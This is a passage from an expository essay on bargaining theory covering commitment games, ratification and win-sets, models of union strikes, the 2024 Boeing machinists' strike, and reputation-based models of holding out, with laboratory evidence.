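| Neither side tries | 50 | 50 |
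| Only this side tries | 75 | 95 |
| Only the other side tries | 25 | 5 |
| Both sides try | 37.5 | 9.5 |
| Chance of breakdown if both try | 25% | 81% |

When *q* is 0.5 and the opponent is trying to commit, a side gets 37.5 by trying too and 25 by holding back. If the opponent isn't trying, the side gets 75 by trying and 50 by holding back. Trying is better either way, so both sides try, and each gets 37.5 instead of the 50 it would have had if neither had tried. The same reasoning holds when *q* is 0.9, but the more reliable commitments leave both sides much worse off, because four in five negotiations now break down and each side averages less than 10.

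When each attempt to commit carries a small fee, as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a moderate demand such as 60 is no safer than a demand of 99, and it brings in less when the other side gives way. Nobody would pay to commit to 50 or less, because a side that waits gets at least 50 anyway unless the other has committed to more than 50, and in that case a commitment to 50 would only cause a clash. Every commitment that anyone makes is therefore to more than 50, and any two such commitments are incompatible.

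### What the result depends on

The argument holds only if commitments can fail. If the opponent is trying to commit, a side gains 50*q*(1 − *q*) by trying too, where *q* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. This gain is 12.5 when *q* is 0.5, about 0.5 when *q* is 0.99, and zero when commitments always succeed. With a fee of 1, trying against such an opponent stops being worthwhile once *q* passes about 0.98.

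Beyond that point, the best reply to a committed opponent is to give way. Game theorists call this game Chicken, after two drivers who head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Negotiations don't break down if both sides know who will yield, but otherwise breakdown can be very common. If attempts to commit always succeed and carry a fee of 1, then in one equilibrium each side tries to commit 98 per cent of the time and 96 per cent of negotiations break down.

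Reliable commitment can therefore make agreement possible again, but only if the sides can settle who goes without. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* reaches a related result for groups that bargain over many rounds. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the surplus. Efficient equilibria also exist, but only when commitments are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. If a majority can decide, every equilibrium is efficient.

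A clash also becomes less attractive if it is worse than having no deal. The Effective Altruism Foundation, in its research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, treats simultaneous commitments to carry out threats as a game of Chicken. Suppose each side in the example loses something in a clash beyond the deal itself. When *q* is 0.5, holding back against an opponent who is trying to commit is better only if the extra loss exceeds 50. When *q* is 0.9, an extra loss of 6 is enough. Schelling expected the fear of deadlock to deter some people from committing. By this reckoning, it should deter threats of serious harm much more than it deters ordinary hard bargaining.

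Timing also matters. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that the 2008 result applies when the sides can attempt commitments only before negotiations begin. Dutta's thesis cites work by Li suggesting that the waste may depend on whether the sides choose a demand and decide to commit to it in one step or two.

The outcome depends even more clearly on what each side can observe. If one side tries to bind itself first, the other can see whether it succeeded before acting. If the first side succeeded, the second gives way. If it failed, the second can make its own attempt without risking a clash. Either way, no value is lost. When *q* is 0.5, the first side's expected payoff is 62.5 and the second's is 37.5. The second side would have expected the same 37.5 if both had tried at once, so the first side gains everything that a clash would have destroyed.

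The second side has to see whether the first side's attempt to commit succeeded, though. Knowing only that the first side tried doesn't help, because trying is still the better choice against an opponent who may have failed. Taking turns would leave neither side worse off, but both would want to go first, which is worth 25 more than going second when *q* is 0.5 and 81 more when *q* is 0.9. More reliable commitments therefore give each side more reason to rush its own through without checking the other's.

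The example also allows only unconditional demands. A side that could commit to demanding 50 if the other side was also committed, and 99 otherwise, would not have to risk a clash.

Finally, the example assumes that two successful commitments end the negotiation for good. If commitments wear off, a clash delays agreement but doesn't destroy the whole surplus, and Ellingsen and Miettinen moved to a model with many rounds in 2014. Negotiators can also help each other out of a deadlock. Once both are stuck, they want to undo the commitments but disagree about whose should go. Schelling advises helping an opponent reinterpret their earlier position so that it permits a moderate concession. The helper must not treat the concession as a victory, or the opponent won't make it.

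### Commitment in the laboratory

People in experiments use commitments, but much less aggressively than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students in Jena divide 12 euros in pairs over 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. One player proposed a division and the other set the lowest share they would accept. If there was no deal, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so the surplus from a deal was 10 euros. In some sessions, responders could first bind themselves irrevocably to a minimum, which the proposer saw. In others, both players could bind themselves at the same time.

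In theory, a responder who can commit should demand 10 euros and leave the proposer with 2. Responders asked for about 6.40 on average, and none asked for 10. They still gained from commitment, earning about 6 euros by the last round, compared with 3.60 without it. Commitment also raised the agreement rate by more than 20 percentage points. Without commitment, proposers kept making low offers and responders kept rejecting them.

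When both players could commit, nearly all had settled on demands of 5 or 6 euros by the end, and hardly any pairs clashed. Agreement became about 2 percentage points more likely with each round, as players gave up their more ambitious demands.

These results count against the idea that two-sided commitment leads to collisions, but the conditions favoured agreement. Commitments were free and never failed, so two players who each committed to 6 euros had no reason to change course. The sum also had an obvious fair split, and players had 16 rounds to find it. The *q*-squared result requires that attempts to commit can fail, and players might be less content with half when they can.

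Many people also keep the option of backing down when they could give it up. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), responders chose a minimum acceptable offer and a penalty for accepting less. Fewer than 40 per cent chose a penalty large enough to make the minimum fully credible, although proposers gave way more often and offered more to those who did. In one version, responders also learned the smallest share that the proposer would accept. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, this made no difference to how responders committed. If so, letting each side see the other's position may prevent fewer clashes among people than it does in the example.

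Sending someone else to negotiate also works, as Schelling expected. Chlaß and Miettinen cite an experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy in which either side could gain by sending a delegate, provided the other side could see how the delegate was paid.

Commitment might do more damage when the parties also have private information, because a side may bind itself to terms the other cannot accept. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, tested a model in which commitment by one side makes agreement less likely for this reason. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for players who cared about more than their own payoff.

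A commitment can also reveal private information, which can help the parties agree. Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2025), in *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining*, tested this online with 2,041 people, each bargaining with a computer program. A seller faced a claim over a faulty phone. Only the seller knew whether a court would award the buyer 50 points or 150, and a trial would cost each side another 30. The seller made one settlement offer. In some versions, the seller could also promise that if the buyer refused and the case went to trial, the seller would pay a research fund as much as the court awarded the buyer.

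The promise should make a low offer more believable, because it costs more to a seller who is bluffing. If the buyer refuses an offer of 20, the promise raises the seller's loss from 180 to 330 when the seller has a weak case, and from 80 to 130 when the case is strong. In equilibrium, buyers should therefore accept an offer of 20 about 68 per cent of the time with the promise, compared with 37.5 per cent when no such promise is possible.

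When sellers could make the promise, trials fell from 54 to 45 per cent for those with strong cases and from 30 to 26 per cent for those with weak ones. But the buyers were programs that followed the theory, and they accepted low offers more readily when the offers came with a promise. The fall in trials therefore shows mainly that some sellers used the promise, and is weak evidence of how human buyers would react. Sellers with strong cases earned about the same as before, and those with weak cases earned slightly less.

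Human buyers, who faced programmed sellers, responded much more weakly. They accepted 19.4 per cent of the low offers that came with a promise, compared with 13.9 per cent when sellers couldn't make promises. They also grew more suspicious of generous offers. An offer of 120 is the most a buyer could hope to keep after a trial, and the programmed sellers never attached a promise to it. Buyers accepted 92 per cent of these offers when no promise was possible, but only 86 per cent when the seller could have made one and hadn't. Two-thirds of the sellers had weak cases and made the generous offer, so the overall share of disputes that human buyers settled fell from about 66 per cent to 64 per cent.

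## Deals that others must ratify

Negotiators often need someone else's approval to complete a deal. A union's negotiators take a tentative contract back to the members for a vote, and an American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. This approval is called ratification here, whether or not it involves a formal vote. A negotiator who needs ratification can refuse an offer more convincingly, like Schelling's agent with fixed instructions. So could an AI agent whose principal had to approve each deal. But the requirement can also cause a strike that neither negotiator wanted.

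### The range of deals that would pass

Suppose each member of a union has a smallest raise they would vote for, and these minimums are spread evenly from 10 to 40 per cent. A raise of 25 per cent satisfies half the members, so a contract needs about that much to pass by simple majority. If ratification requires two-thirds of the votes, the raise has to be 30 per cent.

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other while each also bargains with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home. The same description fits a firm and a union. Putnam calls the set of deals that a side could get ratified its "win-set". A deal has to lie in both win-sets, and any amendment reopens the talks because both sides must approve identical terms.

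A smaller win-set can improve a side's terms or prevent a deal. Suppose the firm and the union settle halfway between the lowest raise that would pass and the highest the firm can pay. The table shows the result under three voting rules.

| Rule | Lowest raise that passes | Settlement if the firm can pay 35% | Settlement if the firm can pay 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds must vote no to reject | 20% | 27.5% | 24% |
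| Simple majority | 25% | 30% | 26.5% |
| Two-thirds must vote yes to accept | 30% | 32.5% | No deal |

If two-thirds of the members must accept, they get another 2.5 points from a firm that can pay a raise of 35 per cent. If the firm can pay only 28 per cent, they get no contract, although 60 per cent of them would have voted for that raise. Haller and Holden (1997), in *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*, show the same trade-off in a formal model, where a group that requires a super-majority can get a larger share of the surplus but risks letting a minority reject a deal that would have benefited the group. Sethi and Yoo, in *Group bargaining*, also find that a group's share rises with the majority it requires.

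Disagreement at home can make the win-set larger. In one of Putnam's examples, 45 per cent of voters like deal A but would rather have no deal than B, another 45 per cent feel the reverse, and the remaining 10 per cent would accept either. Either deal would pass with 55 per cent. If 90 per cent favoured A and rejected B, only A would pass, so the divided electorate gives its negotiator more options. Wage talks rarely work this way, because nearly all union members want a higher raise and differ mainly in how willing they are to strike for it. Putnam suggests that workers in two-income households should be readier to strike than sole breadwinners.

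### Real limits and claimed ones

A union negotiator who says that the members will reject anything below 30 per cent may be telling the truth or bluffing. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called this sort of claim "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". The other side can't easily check the claim, because negotiators usually know their own voters better than their opponents do.

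A negotiator gains most by convincing the opponent that the deal on the table will certainly pass and that anything slightly worse for the negotiator's side will fail. Before the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, President Carter wanted the German chancellor to believe that Congress would not accept an immediate end to oil price controls but that ending them by 1981 was feasible. Carter sent a senior senator to Bonn to make the case, and it worked. The opponent can also bluff, by pretending to doubt that a deal will pass and asking for better terms to cover the risk. A negotiator can prove that a limit is real by putting a deal to a vote and letting it fail.

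Putnam points out that if both negotiators knew exactly what would pass, they would never send voters a deal that would lose. A rejection therefore usually means that somebody misjudged the voters or took a chance on them. In the example, suppose the firm wrongly believes that the members' minimums run from 5 to 35 per cent. It offers 20 per cent, expecting half the members to accept, but only a third do.

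A firm could also make that offer without holding any mistaken belief. Suppose it can pay 28 per cent and thinks the two ranges equally likely. An offer of 25 would pass in either case and leave the firm 3 points below its limit. An offer of 20 would leave it 8 points below but pass only half the time, for an average gain of 4 points if rejection leaves it with nothing. The firm therefore does better by risking rejection, for the same reason that a union might make a high final demand of a firm whose profits it can't see.

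Outright misjudgement seems common, at least in diplomacy. Putnam cites research by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found that governments in international crises seldom tried to assess each other's internal politics and did badly when they tried. The negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics abroad too. Bluffing probably makes this worse. A union's negotiators could correct the firm's mistake by telling it that 20 per cent will fail, but they would have reason to say so even if it weren't true.

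Voters may bargain as well. A voter who expects a rejection to bring a better offer has reason to vote against a deal they would otherwise accept. Putnam mostly assumes instead that people compare a proposed deal with no deal.

Leaders can also lose control of a limit they helped to create. Calling a strike vote is a good way to show an employer that the members are serious, but it may harden the members' attitudes so that they reject the compromise their leaders intended to reach.

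### When leaders choose a strike

So far the union's leaders have only wanted a deal that would pass. Ashenfelter and Johnson (1969), in *Bargaining Theory, Trade Unions, and Industrial Strike Activity*, assume that they also want the union and their own careers to survive. Suppose the leaders know that the firm will never pay what the members expect, but they haven't persuaded the members to expect less by the time the contract expires. If they sign anyway, they may lose the ratification vote, and the members may accuse them of selling out. Calling a strike makes them look like fighters. The strike costs the members pay and shows them that the firm won't give way easily, so they gradually lower their expectations until the leaders can safely sign.

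In the model, the raise the members would accept after a strike of length *S* is

*y*(*S*) = *y*\* + (*y*₀ − *y*\*)e^(−*τS*),

where *y*₀ is what they would accept before a strike, *y*\* is the least they would accept however long the strike lasted, and *τ* is the speed at which their expectations fall. The firm knows this curve and picks the point on it that earns the most profit.

Suppose a firm earns 200 a week before paying 100 in wages, and the new contract will last until week 100. The members want a 30 per cent raise and will never accept less than 10 per cent. Every five weeks of striking halves the gap between the raise they would accept and 10 per cent. If the firm agrees to 30 per cent at once, it keeps 70 a week for 100 weeks, or 7,000. If it waits five weeks, the members will accept 20 per cent, and the firm keeps 80 a week for 95 weeks, or 7,600. Its profit is highest after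 a strike of about eight weeks, when it settles at just under 17 per cent and keeps about 7,670. A firm that earned 450 a week would agree to 30 per cent immediately, because each week of lost production would cost it more than it would save from a smaller raise.

The leaders may know that both sides would do better to sign at 17 per cent on the first day, but they can't expect to win a vote on that deal.

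Some employers have described their strikes in these terms. Ashenfelter and Johnson quote Ford's report to stockholders on its 1967 strike, in which the company said it believed the union's leaders had concluded that "no realistic settlement could be reached and ratified without a strike". Their statistical results for the United States between 1952 and 1967 also fit the model. About 980 strikes began in an average quarter, with about 123 more when unemployment was a percentage point lower and about 62 more when real wages had been growing a percentage point more slowly. But the private-information models predict the same pattern.

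The theory's more distinctive prediction is that members should reject more contracts if something holds raises below their expectations for several years. From 1962 the federal government pressed unions and firms to keep raises within its wage guidelines. Ashenfelter and Johnson cite figures for disputes in which federal mediators met both sides together. Members rejected a contract in 8.7 per cent of these in the 1964 fiscal year, 10.0 per cent in 1965, 11.7 per cent in 1966 and 14.2 per cent in 1967. The rise fits the prediction, although four years of data can't rule out other causes. The rate across all negotiations was probably lower, since the parties called in mediators for the difficult ones.

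The model's main weakness is that it assumes how the members behave. The firm chooses its best option, but the members' demands just fall along an assumed curve. Cramton and Tracy object that these demands are conjectured rather than derived from a bargaining process. Chun and colleagues say that the model leaves Hicks's paradox unresolved, because members who foresaw the curve could accept the final wage on the first day.

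One possible repair is to assume that the members lack information. They can't see what the firm would pay, and they can't easily trust their leaders' account, because leaders who disliked hard bargaining would also say that the firm had no more to give. Cramton and Tracy note that their theory applies here too, with the information gap between the leaders and the members.

### Leaders who strike to keep their jobs

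Later models explain why the members might judge their leaders by how hard they fight. *Bargaining on Behalf of Others and How to Fix It* (Hwang, 2025) models a negotiation with a principal and a replaceable agent on each side. Long negotiations burden some agents more than others, and a principal can't tell how much they burden its own agent. The agent who makes the offers also knows more than its principal about how likely the other side is to give way. In some of the model's equilibria, the principal replaces agents who don't bargain aggressively, because it suspects them of avoiding the effort. Agents then bargain aggressively even when they expect this to fail and hurt their own side.

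Suppose the members would lose 3 in a strike, while their leader would lose 1 in a strike and 5 if voted out. The leader has good reason to think the firm has made its last offer, but the members don't know this. If they vote out leaders who settle early, this one calls a strike, because losing 1 is better than losing 5. The members lose 3 and gain nothing. Their rule can still be sensible overall, because it also removes leaders who would have settled early with a firm that had more to give.

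Hwang builds on Cai's 2000 model, in which only one side uses an agent. Cai's agents delay a deal to show that delay does them little harm, even though it doesn't improve the terms. Hwang objects that this would work in practice only if union leaders who strike and win nothing were better at getting good deals than leaders who don't strike, and the members knew it. Hwang's own model avoids this assumption but has many equilibria, including some in which principals never replace their agents and agents have no reason to try to impress them.

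Leaders can also settle for too little. Chun and colleagues describe a model in which union leaders care mostly about how many members the union has. The leaders of a weak union may strike to help it survive, but those of a strong one may accept less than their members could expect to win by striking. Chun and colleagues suggest this could explain some of the unofficial strikes in the United States in the 1940s and 1960s.

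### The Boeing strike of 2024

In September 2024 the leaders of the International Association of Machinists (IAM) recommended a contract to about 33,000 workers at Boeing, and almost all who voted rejected it. ABC13's *Boeing union workers reject contract; 96% vote to strike* reports that the union had asked for a 40 per cent raise over four years and that the tentative agreement gave 25 per cent. Jon Holden, who led the union's Seattle-area district, told members that the leaders recommended it because "we can't guarantee we can achieve more in a strike".

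The union's rules favoured acceptance. Members could reject the contract by a simple majority, but a strike needed a separate two-thirds vote. According to Air Freight News, a rejected contract would still take effect if the strike vote fell short. This had happened at a Boeing plant in Wichita in 2002, when only 61 per cent voted to strike and the workers got a contract that fewer than 40 per cent had supported. If everyone who votes against a contract also votes to strike, the union's rules are equivalent to the rule in the first row of the earlier table, under which a raise of only 20 per cent would pass.

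The vote on 12 September was far from that threshold. Fortune (2024) reports that 94.6 per cent voted against the contract and 96 per cent voted to strike. The strike began just after midnight and lasted 53 days. Boeing made four formal offers, and the members voted on three.

| Vote | Raise over four years | Cash payments | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | 25% | $3,000 | 5.4% |
| 23 October | 35% | $7,000, plus $5,000 towards retirement | 36% |
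| 4 November | 38% | $12,000, as pay or towards retirement | 59% |

Sinclair and Hamilton (2024) give the terms of the September offer, and Bloomberg Government's *Boeing CEO's Effort to Rebuild Planemaker Suffers Strike Setback* (2024) gives the October raise and vote. The IAM provides the final terms and puts the compounded raise at 43.65 per cent. Boeing also reinstated an incentive plan with a guaranteed minimum payout of 4 per cent a year.

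Little evidence suggests that the union's leaders were bluffing about what members would accept. They urged members to vote for Boeing's September offer and did not publicly warn the company that it would fail. They could have been staging a defeat to prove that they needed more, but leaders who wanted to do that would be unlikely to endorse the offer.

Boeing clearly misread the members. CBS News' *Boeing workers go on strike after overwhelming votes to reject contract offer* reports that, after the vote, the company said the agreement with the union's leaders "was not acceptable to the members". It is less clear whether the leaders misread them too. Holden's argument was about what a strike could win from Boeing, so the leaders may have known that the vote would be difficult and still thought the offer was the best available. They may also have made their own task harder, because a 25 per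 cent raise was bound to be hard to sell after a demand for 40 per cent and a vote to authorise a strike. The World Socialist Web Site (2024), a partisan outlet hostile to the union's leadership, reports that 99.9 per cent of voting members backed that authorisation in July.

By October, Boeing could no longer doubt that the limit was real, yet workers still rejected its offer of 35 per cent. The voting rules also made a settlement harder once the strike had begun. In September, a strike needed a two-thirds vote, so with 64 per cent in favour the contract would have taken effect. In October, a 64 per cent vote against the offer prolonged the strike.

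The last two votes offer some support for Ashenfelter and Johnson. The October and November offers were worth much the same in cash, and the raise differed by only 3 points, yet support rose from 36 to 59 per cent. Between September and October, each extra point of raise had come with about 3 percentage points more support. At that rate, the 38 per cent raise would have lost with about 45 per cent of the vote. The rest of the increase suggests that members had become willing to accept less. They had by then lost another two weeks' pay, and Oman Observer's *Boeing Union approves the new contract, ending a costly strike* reports that the union's leaders had warned them about Boeing's future offers. In Labor Notes' *Boeing Machinists End 53-Day Strike with 38 Percent Raise* (2024), one striker who still voted no said there had been "a lot of intimidation from our CEO".

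Other parts of the theory fit less well. In the theory, union leaders call a strike because they are afraid to sign a contract that the members would hate, but Boeing's union leaders signed one and the members overruled them. The theory also treats a strike as against the members' interests. This one cost them 53 days' wages, or about 15 per cent of a year's pay, apart from any strike benefits. The Oman Observer puts the cumulative raise at just over 27 per cent in the September offer and more than 43 per cent in the final contract. In the contract's last year alone, that difference is worth about 16 per cent of a year's pay at the old rate. The members who voted no in September seem to have judged better than their leaders how much more Boeing would pay.

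Both sides would still have been better off signing the November terms in September, but the members might not have ratified them then. They had asked for a 40 per cent raise and had not yet lost any pay. If they accepted 38 per cent only because they had spent several weeks on strike, even a better-informed Boeing could have avoided the strike only by offering more than it eventually paid.

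## A reputation for not giving in

A union can strike not only to win the current contract but also to convince the employer that it will always hold out, so that it gets better offers for years afterwards. An employer may likewise sit through a strike it could have ended cheaply, to show that it won't give in easily. The idea is familiar, but Chun and colleagues find that economists have paid it surprisingly little attention.

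Opponents may see through the tactic. Suppose a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and a different rival considers opening in each town in turn. The chain can start a price war that hurts both sides, or it can share the market. In the last town it has no later rivals to impress, so it shares. The rivals can work this out, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not deter the last rival, and the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain never fights. The economist Reinhard Selten published this puzzle in 1978.

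### A small chance of stubbornness

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt among rivals about the chain changes the answer. If rivals think there is, say, a 1 per cent chance that the chain is a stubborn type that always fights, an ordinary chain can fight too and pass for a stubborn one.

In Kreps and Wilson's model, even a small chance that the chain is stubborn can deter many rivals. Suppose a rival would gain as much from sharing a market as it would lose in a price war, and the chain would gain more by keeping a rival out than it would lose in a price war. The rival in the last town stays out only if it thinks the chance of a fight is above one half. One town earlier, an ordinary chain fights some of the time, which makes a fight twice as likely as stubbornness, so that rival stays out if it thinks the chance of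 stubbornness is above a quarter. Each extra town left halves this threshold, and with seven towns left it is below 1 per cent. Rivals therefore stay out of the first 14 towns, although they are 99 per cent sure that the chain is ordinary.

The rivals in those 14 towns give way without a price war. Much the same happens in bargaining if only one side might be stubborn. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, recount Roger Myerson's result that if the two sides can make offers often, the other side almost immediately accepts the stubborn demand. A reputation on one side therefore changes the terms of the deal but hardly delays it.

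Delay comes from reputations on both sides. Levin (2006) explains in lecture notes on the model, *Bargaining and Reputation*, that neither side then wants to show that it is ordinary, because that basically means admitting defeat.

### How both sides come to hold out

In Abreu and Gul's model, a stubborn type always demands the same share and accepts nothing less. An ordinary bargainer would rather take a poor deal than none, but can pretend to be stubborn by making the same demand. Suppose a firm and a union have 100 to share and each demands 60. Each has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn, and a deal loses about a tenth of its value with each period of delay.

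Either side could propose 50 each, but a union that did so would show that it was ordinary, while the firm might still be stubborn. The firm would then have good reason to keep demanding 60, and the union would soon accept 40. Abreu and Gul prove that this happens almost at once when both sides can make offers often enough, whatever the order of the offers. So proposing a compromise is no better than giving in, and each side only has to decide how long to hold out.

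If the union gives in now, it gets 40. Waiting one period costs it about a tenth of that, or 4. If the firm gives in first, the union gets 60 instead of 40, a gain of 20. The cost and the expected gain balance when the firm gives in at a rate of 4/20, or 0.2 per period. If the firm were quicker than that, an ordinary union would always wait a little longer. If the firm were slower, an ordinary union would give in immediately. In equilibrium, each side therefore gives in at a rate of 0.2 per period. For two equal bargainers who each demand a share *a* and discount the future at rate *r*, the rate is

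*r*(1 − *a*)/(2*a* − 1).

Stubborn types never give in, so a side that keeps holding out looks more and more likely to be one.

| Periods without agreement | Chance that the other side is stubborn | Share of disputes that last this long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% |
| 5 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 37% | 2% |
| 15 | 100% | 0.25% |

By about period 15, every ordinary bargainer has given in. If both sides are still holding out then, both are stubborn and will never agree. This happens in one in 400 negotiations.

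Most disputes are short, and half end within two periods. They are still expensive. An ordinary union could give in at the start and get 40. Since waiting is no better and no worse, it expects 40 from waiting as well, and so does an ordinary firm. Together they expect 80 out of 100, so delay destroys a fifth of the surplus. (The exact figure is slightly higher, because stubborn bargainers do a little worse than ordinary ones.)

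This loss stays the same if the sides become more patient or stubborn types become rarer. If each side lost half as much from delay, both would give in half as quickly and disputes would last twice as long. If the chance of stubbornness were 1 per cent, the last ordinary bargainers would hold out until period 23. In both cases each side would still expect to get 40. The loss grows if stubborn types demand more. If they asked for 70, delay would destroy two-fifths of the surplus.

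Faster bargaining reduces waste in screening models but not in Abreu and Gul's model, where frequent offers turn the talks into a contest of endurance. Software agents that held out to avoid looking weak could therefore waste as much of the surplus as people do, though perhaps in less time.

The contest resembles the war of attrition over private costs, except that here each side knows what delay costs the other and is unsure only whether the other will ever give in. Unlike the older model, which has infinitely many equilibria, it has only one, because both sides must run out of ordinary types at the same moment. If the last ordinary firm gave in while some ordinary unions were still holding out, those unions would know that any remaining firm was stubborn, so they would give in at once. An ordinary firm that expected this would hold on a little longer.

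### When the sides are unequal

The two sides in the example are equally matched. If one side is stronger, the weaker one must sometimes give in at the start, just often enough that both run out of ordinary types at the same time. The table shows the results for ordinary bargainers when the firm has various advantages over the union.

| Firm's advantage | Chance that the union gives in at once | Firm expects | Union expects | Lost |
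|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Delay costs it 9% a period, not 10% | 26% | 45 | 40 | 15 |
| It has a 10% chance of being stubborn, not 5% | 50% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Delay costs it 5% a period, not 10% | 78% | 56 | 40 | 4 |

The union does no worse when the firm is stronger. All of the firm's gain comes from disputes that no longer happen.

As stubborn types become very rare on both sides, a less patient union almost always gives in at once, and the waste disappears. Abreu and Gul show that this is what normally happens, and that waste survives only when the two sides' patience and demands happen to balance exactly. Even then, the waste is small if stubborn types make a wide enough range of demands, because ordinary bargainers choose to imitate the ones who ask for barely more than their share. Each side's share depends on its relative patience, so a firm that discounts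 the future half as fast as the union gets about two-thirds.

These results limit how much conflict can be explained by stubbornness, but less than they first appear to. The waste can disappear very slowly as stubbornness becomes rarer. In the second row of the table, where the sides are almost equal, cutting the chance of stubbornness from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent still leaves a loss of 10. The range of believable demands may also be narrow, since few exact figures rest on the kind of principle Schelling thought a demand needs.

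Bargainers can also hurt each other while they wait, as a union does when it pickets a firm's suppliers. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) extends the model to bargainers who choose actions as well as offers in every period. Levin reports that when stubbornness is rare, the predicted division is the one Nash derived for players who choose threats before bargaining. If that is right, a reputation for not giving in helps a side more when it can hurt the other during the wait.

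### A series of contracts

Abreu and Gul model a single negotiation, but a firm and a union negotiate every few years. *Commitment and strikes in wage bargaining* (Calabuig and Olcina, 2000) applies stubborn types to a long series of contracts. Chun and colleagues know of no other paper that explicitly models strikes as a way to build a reputation.

For each contract, the union and the firm act at the same time: the union demands a wage and the firm offers one. If the offer at least matches the demand, they sign. Otherwise there is a strike and both get nothing from that round. Each side has a fall-back that is better than a strike. The workers could earn a wage elsewhere, and the shareholders could invest elsewhere for a return. A "fighting" union always demands the highest wage that the firm could pay without losing its shareholders. A "tough" firm always offers the lowest wage at which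 the workers would stay.

An ordinary firm has two reasons to refuse a high demand. The union may be bluffing, and the firm can pass for tough by offering the lowest wage. Any other offer permanently reveals that it is ordinary, so a side that wants a reputation for toughness has to start with the first contract. But an ordinary firm can't refuse forever, because it could at least get its fall-back by conceding. Calabuig and Olcina prove that each side has a maximum number of strikes it will sit through while the other keeps to its extreme demand. The side with the higher maximum wins. If it is also patient enough compared with its opponent, its average payoff comes close to what it demanded.

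On this account, the winner is the side that is more patient, seemed more likely to be stubborn at the start, or has the worse fallback. A poor fallback helps because a side with less to go back to loses less by fighting on. Size helps in the same way as patience, since a national union that bargains with ten small firms in turn can spread the cost of an early strike over ten times as many contracts as any one firm can. Calabuig and Olcina suggest that this is why some employers prefer to deal with as many separate unions as possible.

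They also conclude that strikes should cluster early in a relationship and be more common where profits are high and fall-backs are poor. The proof doesn't really support this, because it only sets a maximum number of strikes, which can be implausibly high. Suppose each contract is worth 100, each side could fall back on 20, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn. If each contract matters half as much to the parties as the one before it, the formula allows about 350 strikes, which would take about a thousand years with three-year contracts. If each matters nine-tenths as much, the formula allows more than 400,000. Profits and fall-backs change this maximum, but the actual number of strikes could be far below it.

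Chun and colleagues complain instead that a typical union's strikes don't cluster in its first few years, and that France has had strikes regularly for generations. In the model a reputation lasts for ever, because a stubborn side never changes. Chun and colleagues would prefer a theory closer to Hicks's remark that a union must strike occasionally to keep its threat credible. Reputations would then fade, perhaps as leaders and managers are replaced, and the parties would have to fight again to renew them. Nobody seems to have worked out such a theory in detail for strikes.

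### Imitation in the laboratory

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in a series of experiments. They introduced stubborn types into the game, and many of the other participants imitated them, as the theory predicts. Others opened with demands low enough to be compatible with the stubborn types' demands, which suggests that some people are accommodating by habit, just as others are obstinate.

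The model's numerical predictions fitted less well. Participants made aggressive demands more often, and held out for longer, than the model predicts. This error is fairly encouraging for a theory of costly breakdown, because it means that real people given the chance to look stubborn wasted more than expected.

What players know about their opponent can matter too. *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, by Malik, Mihm and colleagues, also includes stubborn types who never move from a fixed position. Men were more likely than women to imitate these types when players didn't know each other's gender, but the difference disappeared when they knew it. Abreu and Gul's model would not produce this pattern, because behaviour in it depends only on patience, demands and the chance that a player is stubborn.

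Both experiments test half of the theory, and they show that people will imitate stubborn bargainers whom the experimenters have introduced. They can't show how common such bargainers are in wage talks, or whether negotiators there believe they exist.

### Evidence from actual strikes

The field evidence is thin. Calabuig and Olcina rely on two studies by other researchers. Sergi Jiménez-Martín found two kinds of strike in Spain. Long strikes ended with workers accepting less, which fits the private-information models, while short ones slightly raised the wage settlement. Calabuig and Olcina interpret the short strikes as displays of toughness that have little to do with that year's economic conditions. But the short strikes could also have been ordinary pressure on firms that had hoped to pay less.

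The other study, by Michael Huberman and Denise Young, covers Canadian strikes between 1901 and 1914. They interpret the waves of strikes as wars of attrition over union representation and working conditions at the start of bargaining relationships. The timing fits a theory in which reputations form early, but it fits an ordinary war of attrition over recognition equally well, because the parties mostly have to fight over recognition only once.

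Neither pattern shows that a side does better in later talks because of how it behaved in earlier ones, which is what would set reputation apart. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same firms and unions over several contracts and separate what opponents had learned about stubbornness from what they had learned about profits. A firm that sits through a ten-week strike may be obstinate or having a bad year, and the union will want to know which before it makes its next demand.

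### Where stubborn types come from

The theory requires some bargainers who will not change their demands, and its results depend on exactly which offers they refuse. Abreu and Gul give a referee's example in which the stubborn type demands 60 but would secretly accept 48. An ordinary opponent could then offer 48 to test whether it was facing a stubborn bargainer. A stubborn bargainer would accept, while an ordinary one might refuse and hold out for more, so being thought stubborn would no longer be an advantage.

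Abreu and Gul call these types irrational, but describe them as following a rule of thumb or a bargaining convention. They concede that it is odd for a slight irrationality to determine the whole outcome, but reply that slight impatience does the same in Rubinstein's model. The comparison between the theories is fair, but it gives no reason to expect stubborn bargainers in any particular negotiation.

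Shinsuke Kambe proposed a different source of stubbornness in the 1990s. In his model, both sides start out ordinary and choose their opening demands freely. Each side may then, with a small probability, become so attached to its own demand that it can no longer accept less. This resembles the one-off commitments that may or may not hold, but here neither side can see whether the other has become stuck. The model also removes the need to assume that stubborn people arrive with particular demands already in mind.

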